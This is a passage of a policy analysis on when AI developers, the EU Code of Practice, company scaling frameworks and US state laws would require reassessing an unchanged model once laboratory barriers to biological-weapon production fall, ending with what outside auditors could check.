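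Hosting platforms can also remove the model or ask for identification before a download. They would have to keep half of would-be misusers from getting a copy to bring Model M's gain back to 0.03, which is unlikely a year after release. Tse and colleagues note that people re-upload modified versions, often without the original restrictions on use. Removal might still stop casual users and slow the spread of new variants.

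For very large models, companies that rent out computers could be a second checkpoint, because few people own enough hardware to run one themselves. This checkpoint works best early on. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less, so someone seeking to misuse a model could soon get the same help from one that runs at home.

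Stronger controls on supply are the most promising response, because they work whichever model a misuser has. The record for Model M assumes that acquisition always succeeds. If better checks on orders and customers made it succeed only half the time, the gain would fall from 0.06 to 0.03. A further improvement would leave some margin. But the developer can't impose such checks, and the survey by Williams and colleagues may make them look more effective than they would be here. The safeguards in that survey combined compulsory DNA screening with restrictions inside the models, and open-weight models lose most of those restrictions.

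The developer still fully controls what it publishes next. If the judgment on Model M has failed, the developer should stop using that judgment for Model N, keep Model N's weights private, and review any hosted models that relied on the same evidence. It could also leave more of the hazardous material out of the training data for later open models. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because further training can't easily reactivate something the model never learned.

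The evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect from halving some of the biological data for gpt-oss. A user can also supply the missing information later, for example by letting the model search for it. Filtering takes place before training, so a developer that waits for a laboratory trial to show a problem will be too late to filter the data for any model it has already trained.

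An expiry date is still worth setting, even though it can't protect people from Model M itself. After that date, the developer may not cite the old judgment to support a new release and must publish a fresh assessment of the old model.

### Who looks again when the developer has moved on

By the time the bottleneck falls, the head of safety who owns Model M's record may have left, and the company may have closed. Even a healthy company earns little from an old model that people run themselves. According to Tse and colleagues, it isn't yet settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

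One advantage of open weights is that other people can re-evaluate the model without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and published an assessment dated 22 days after the release. If a company shuts down a hosted model, outsiders may be unable to test it again.

In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open weights at that point. It proposed that the government monitor them instead and be ready to act if the evidence of risk grew. NTIA wrote the report under a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. CAISI now does part of the monitoring through its assessments, but these concentrate on models, and rerunning its tests wouldn't show that novices had become better at production.

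There is a bigger gap in deciding what to do with the results. Zhang cites the NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute as recognising that restricting open releases is one of the strongest safeguards, but finds no clear mechanism for escalating to such restrictions. A monitoring body could therefore establish that a barrier had fallen and have no agreed next step.

The shared laboratory watch could take over collecting the evidence about production, which it would gather anyway. A public body such as CAISI could keep a list of widely used open models and recalculate their risk whenever the watch reported a significant change. It would need the original record, including the confidential part, so the developer should deposit a copy with it before release, along with enough money for a few years of reviews. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and the developer is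 most likely to pay while it still wants permission, or at least public support, to publish.

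## What company policies and laws require when laboratory conditions change

The developer of Model M set its own expiry date and triggers, but another developer might do only what its published policy or the law requires. In the test case for those requirements, Model M is a hosted model, nobody has changed it since September 2026, and no incident has occurred. A new trial then finds that 10 in 100 novices complete production, up from 1 in 100. Would a policy or law require anyone to reassess Model M, and by when? How would they learn about the trial?

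### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Z.ai weren't on the list of signatories. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can request information, get access to models and have them recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

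The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) comes closest to requiring a record like Model M's. Before release, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report and carry out a full new risk assessment.

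So in the test case, the developer must update its report if it listed a condition about production. If it listed only conditions about the model, such as further training, a more general duty still applies. Signatories must update a report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. A tenfold rise in production success should qualify, though a developer with a vague justification could dispute that.

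Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive) and affordances are all unchanged. The glossary does not define "affordances", and whether Model M is exempt depends on what the word covers.

An appendix lists affordances together with "other systemic risk sources". Some items are clearly affordances, such as the tools and physical systems a model can use. Another item is the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Easier production increases their capacity, so the exemption doesn't apply if that item counts as an affordance.

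The narrower reading seems more natural, though. The same appendix distinguishes affordances from "contextual factors", and the capacity of misusers sounds like a contextual factor. Where Samwald and colleagues give examples of changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances, they mention further training, additional tools and more computing power during use. All of these change the model or the way it runs. A regulator could still argue for the broader reading, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. (The template from METR with a similar exemption draws mainly on the Code.)

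The exemption covers only the scheduled update, so the developer still has to act once it knows a listed condition has occurred. The exemption matters most when nobody has noticed the change, because a scheduled review might be the only reason to look. The older Model L wouldn't get a scheduled update on either reading, since it isn't among the developer's most capable models.

### How the developer would find out, and how fast it must act

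Under the Code, the developer should finish an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the reason for it. By comparison, the developer has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, so a month or two might be reasonable for a reassessment that needs only computer-based tests. After approving the update, the developer normally has five business days to give it to the AI Office.

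That period doesn't start until the developer becomes aware of the change, and a developer that isn't watching laboratories may stay unaware for a long time. The Code requires monitoring after release and gives 11 example methods, including user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and watching public forums, but none involves laboratory conditions. Signatories also have to gather information that isn't specific to one model, for example through literature reviews, expert panels and forecasts. The suggested forecasts cover algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use, but not laboratory technology.

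These are only examples, so a developer is free to add laboratories. The more serious problem is that a developer has to gather model-independent information only as part of a full risk assessment. Between full assessments, it has to run lighter tests of the model, monitor it after release, and attend to incidents. It could therefore meet its duties without learning about the trial until the next full assessment, which might start only because someone had learned about the trial. The developer can avoid this by including its laboratory indicators in the monitoring after release, since one purpose of that monitoring is to show whether a report needs updating.

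The company's whole risk framework is due for review every 12 months, or sooner if the risk from one of its models has materially changed. This review might catch the problem, but it covers the company's procedures rather than Model M itself. It must also cover how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next year, but need not cover how laboratories will change.

### What the Code requires if the risk is too high

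For chemical and biological risks, signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do. Model M's capabilities have not changed, so it stays in the same tier. Samwald and colleagues allow companies to add risk estimates to their tiers, and a developer that did so would see Model M's gain rise from 0.006 to 0.06. A developer that used capabilities alone would have to notice that the tier no longer showed the risk was acceptable.

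The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk. It lists the capacity of misusers as one of these sources, whether or not that capacity is an affordance, so the margin should leave room for production to become easier. Model M started with a fivefold margin, since its gain was 0.006 and its limit was 0.03. That margin would last about 2.3 years if production success doubled every year, or just over eight months if it rose tenfold every year, as in the example.

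If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must ensure that risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it continues. It must strengthen its safeguards, reassess the risk and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is stricter than a rule that applies only once the risk reaches the limit.

A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model it has already assessed, if the newer model scores no higher on relevant tests and creates no materially different risk scenario. The signatory can then skip independent testing and the six-monthly updates. If the older model can no longer serve as a reference, the signatory has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

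This would reopen the judgment on a model that had relied on Model M. But the reference model that replaces Model M could rest on the same outdated laboratory evidence. A model released before the Code's publication can qualify as a reference without a full assessment under the Code if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory should check the date of the laboratory evidence behind any replacement.

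### Anthropic's calendar

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July, the regular reporting schedule would trigger a review in the test case. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers all its publicly deployed models, including older and weaker ones. If Model M belonged to Anthropic, it would come up for review even if nobody had noticed the trial.

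A report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change just after that date might still not appear until the next report, about seven months later. Anthropic also publishes analyses between reports, but the trial wouldn't prompt one, because Anthropic publishes them only when it deploys a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

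For each threat, a Risk Report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also cover the evidence on each model's capabilities and any other considerations material to the analysis. Laboratory conditions are clearly material, but the policy doesn't mention them, so a report could be completed on time and still rely on an old trial.

An unchanged model could also cross a threshold if production became easier. Whether a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons, depends partly on how hard the laboratory work is. CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This comparison holds AI constant but lets laboratory conditions change, which is the right choice for detecting when a production bottleneck has disappeared.

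Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do if the risk has risen. They must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. No response to a higher risk is automatic, whereas in Model M's record restrictions begin by default if the judgment lapses.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is built mainly around new deployments. OpenAI measures the most dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment". It reviews its tracked categories of capability periodically, at no fixed interval, or when it learns significant new information. The trial might count as such information, but the review would concern the category.

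OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. That is a fixed baseline, like the one suggested for open releases, but it leaves open whether "tools" includes laboratory tools. Suppose production success in 2021 was also 1 in 100. Model M's gain could then be any of these:

| Laboratories without the model | Laboratories with the model | Model M's gain |
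|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2021 | 0.006 |
| Current | Current | 0.06 |
| 2021 | Current | 0.078 |

The comparison should use current laboratories on both sides and keep only the information and AI tools at their 2021 level. If both sides used 2021 laboratories, the gain would never change, however easy production became, and using them on only one side would attribute to Model M improvements it did not cause.

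OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold depends even more on outside technology. One way to reach it is for a model connected to equipment to complete the full cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if another company built a better laboratory robot. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but only if somebody tested the old model with the new equipment.

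OpenAI introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and kept its earlier framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new document commits OpenAI to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, as the EU Code requires. It also allows OpenAI to draw on outside research, market analyses and experts, and says the company "may" reassess a model after release. A developer that used these provisions well could catch the test case, but the word "may" leaves the timing of reassessment to OpenAI.

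In the same framework, OpenAI's reasoning about nuclear and radiological weapons is close to a bottleneck judgment. It points to significant physical barriers, such as access to nuclear material and specialised equipment, as well as classified information. OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats and plans more research on nuclear and radiological ones. The barriers to nuclear weapons have lasted a long time, so a long interval between reviews would probably be fine, but the next review should still have a date.

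### Google DeepMind and Meta

When Google DeepMind (2025) updated its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Extra levels can give earlier warning that a model is improving, but an unchanged model won't reach a new level just because laboratory work gets easier. Google has signed the EU Code, so for each model the safety chapter covers, it has to list the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

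Meta has its own framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. Since Meta was not a signatory to the Code in April 2026, outsiders can't assume it prepares the same list of conditions for the AI Office. The AI Act still applies to any Meta model that poses systemic risk in Europe.

### US state laws

Companies wrote their safety policies before legislators acted. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

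SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither reporting duty applies to the test case, because Model M is neither new nor modified and no incident has occurred. The yearly review covers the framework, so it needn't include a new assessment of Model M.

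However, the law also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If the framework required a new assessment after a given rise in novices' success, skipping the assessment would be a violation, so a voluntary trigger would have legal force. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework and can amend it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify it along with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied only California's reporting triggers, a change in laboratory conditions still wouldn't require anyone to reassess Model M. Adding a trigger for such changes would be easiest while legislators are still writing the law.

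### The results side by side

| Rule | Does anyone have to reassess Model M? | By when? | How would they find out? | What if the risk is too high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, once the developer has reason to think its justification has failed | A "reasonable" time after it becomes aware | Its own monitoring, with no examples about laboratories | Stronger safeguards, restriction or withdrawal |
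| Anthropic's scaling policy | Yes, in the next Risk Report | About seven months at most | Its own risk analysis | Company leaders decide |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not clearly, though new information can prompt a review of the category | No fixed date | Internal research and outside experts | Safeguards at "High", a halt to development at "Critical" |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Possibly, if a documented condition occurs | No fixed date | Outside research, market analyses and experts | No deployment without further safeguards |
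| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Yearly, for the framework | Whatever the framework provides | Penalties for not following the framework |

The EU Code and Anthropic's policy complement each other because the policy guarantees scheduled reviews of old models, and the Code obliges signatories to act on what they find. Anthropic has to follow both in Europe, so it could use each Risk Report to check the conditions it has listed for the AI Office.

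A few short amendments would deal with most of the test case. The Code could include laboratory technology among its examples of trends to forecast, and limit the six-month exemption to models for which the physical barriers are also unchanged. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai needs a similar addition. Anthropic could add the failure of a laboratory assumption to its reasons for publishing an analysis between Risk Reports.

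### Whether a company will keep its commitments

A company can also change its policy before a trigger is met. In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI. Anthropic removed that pledge in its rewrite of 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

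The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it. The complaint is fair even if Anthropic's argument is right, because the company could have foreseen competition when it made the promise.

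Some conditional promises remain. For example, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise covers only models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If production became easy, the promise still wouldn't cover a model below that threshold, however much the model helped with biological weapons. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

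Developers would be especially tempted to use the argument about competitors after a laboratory barrier fell, because the change would affect all their models at once. Model M's developer could then cite an equally good rival as a reason to drop its own default restriction. But the change would also give regulators a single event to which all developers could respond together. A legal trigger based on the findings of a shared laboratory watch would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of acting first.

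Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, it had to do a comprehensive assessment only after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements to a model. An unchanged model would have met neither condition. The February rewrite introduced Risk Reports on all deployed models, so Anthropic is now more likely to reassess in the test case. However, it has promised less about what it will do afterwards.

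Developers can also miss smaller commitments. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that short deadlines led to rushed testing. The delay hardly mattered and the reason for the change was sensible, but if a developer lengthens an interval after missing a deadline, outsiders need evidence that the longer interval is still safe.

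A policy can also be too vague to break. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that without a stated level of assurance for safeguards, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A precise trigger, such as 5 in 100 novices, makes a company's failure to act much easier to see. That gives outsiders some protection, but it also gives the company a reason to prefer vague wording.

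### Is a fixed interval worth having?

An industry submission on the draft EU Code objected that assessing companies' frameworks every six months wasn't "risk-based". The final version requires an assessment every 12 months. The objection has some merit, because staff who spend their time confirming that nothing has changed have less time for new risks. Anthropic had similar trouble with its three-month deadline.

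One interval can't suit every barrier. If the failure rate is constant, a barrier with a median time to failure of 20 years has a 1.7% chance of failing within six months, while one with a median of two years has a 16% chance. A developer with good evidence that its barrier will last could reasonably ask for a longer interval.

But "risk-based" reporting usually means reporting when something about the model changes, and in the test case the model doesn't change. A calendar date prompts a review even when everyone has overlooked the event that should have triggered one. The review need not take much work, since Samwald and colleagues let signatories reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For Model M, a routine six-monthly update could consist of the latest laboratory readings, the recalculated gain and a new date. A full reassessment would follow only if those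 readings justified one.

### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor doesn't need to repeat a laboratory trial to find out whether a developer followed its rules. Most of the evidence is in the company's own documents. Under the EU Code, signatories have to keep detailed information about their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. For Model M, an auditor could check:

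- whether the conditions that would end the judgment include one about production, stated precisely enough for an outsider to tell when it has been met
- when the laboratory evidence was collected, including any evidence that Model M's successors inherited
- who received the indicator readings, when they learned of the new trial, and how long the reassessment took
- whether the developer actually restricted the model if the rule required it.

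The hardest date to establish is when the developer became aware of the evidence, because a company could have ignored it or discussed it only in private messages. A public notice from the shared laboratory watch would help. If the watch reported the trial on 1 February, the developer could hardly claim in June that it hadn't known.

A review of procedures alone can miss outdated evidence. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but that review doesn't assess substantive outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and covered Model M, even if the report relied on a laboratory trial from three years earlier.

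Anthropic also has a fuller external review, in which outsiders assess the reasoning in a Risk Report and publish their disagreements. Reviewers normally have 30 days and cannot have a financial interest in the company. The review is required only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. However, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of a whole report or a single section.

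The trust could use that power to have someone examine the biology section after a surprising trial, but the reviewer would need the right expertise. Anthropic's criteria emphasise experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but the question here is how many people can now do the laboratory work. The EU Code requires independent evaluators to have expertise in both the particular risk and model testing, which is a better standard for this case. Even an auditor with both could only judge whether the developer's evidence was recent and its reasoning sound. If the last trial was too old, someone would still have to run a new one.
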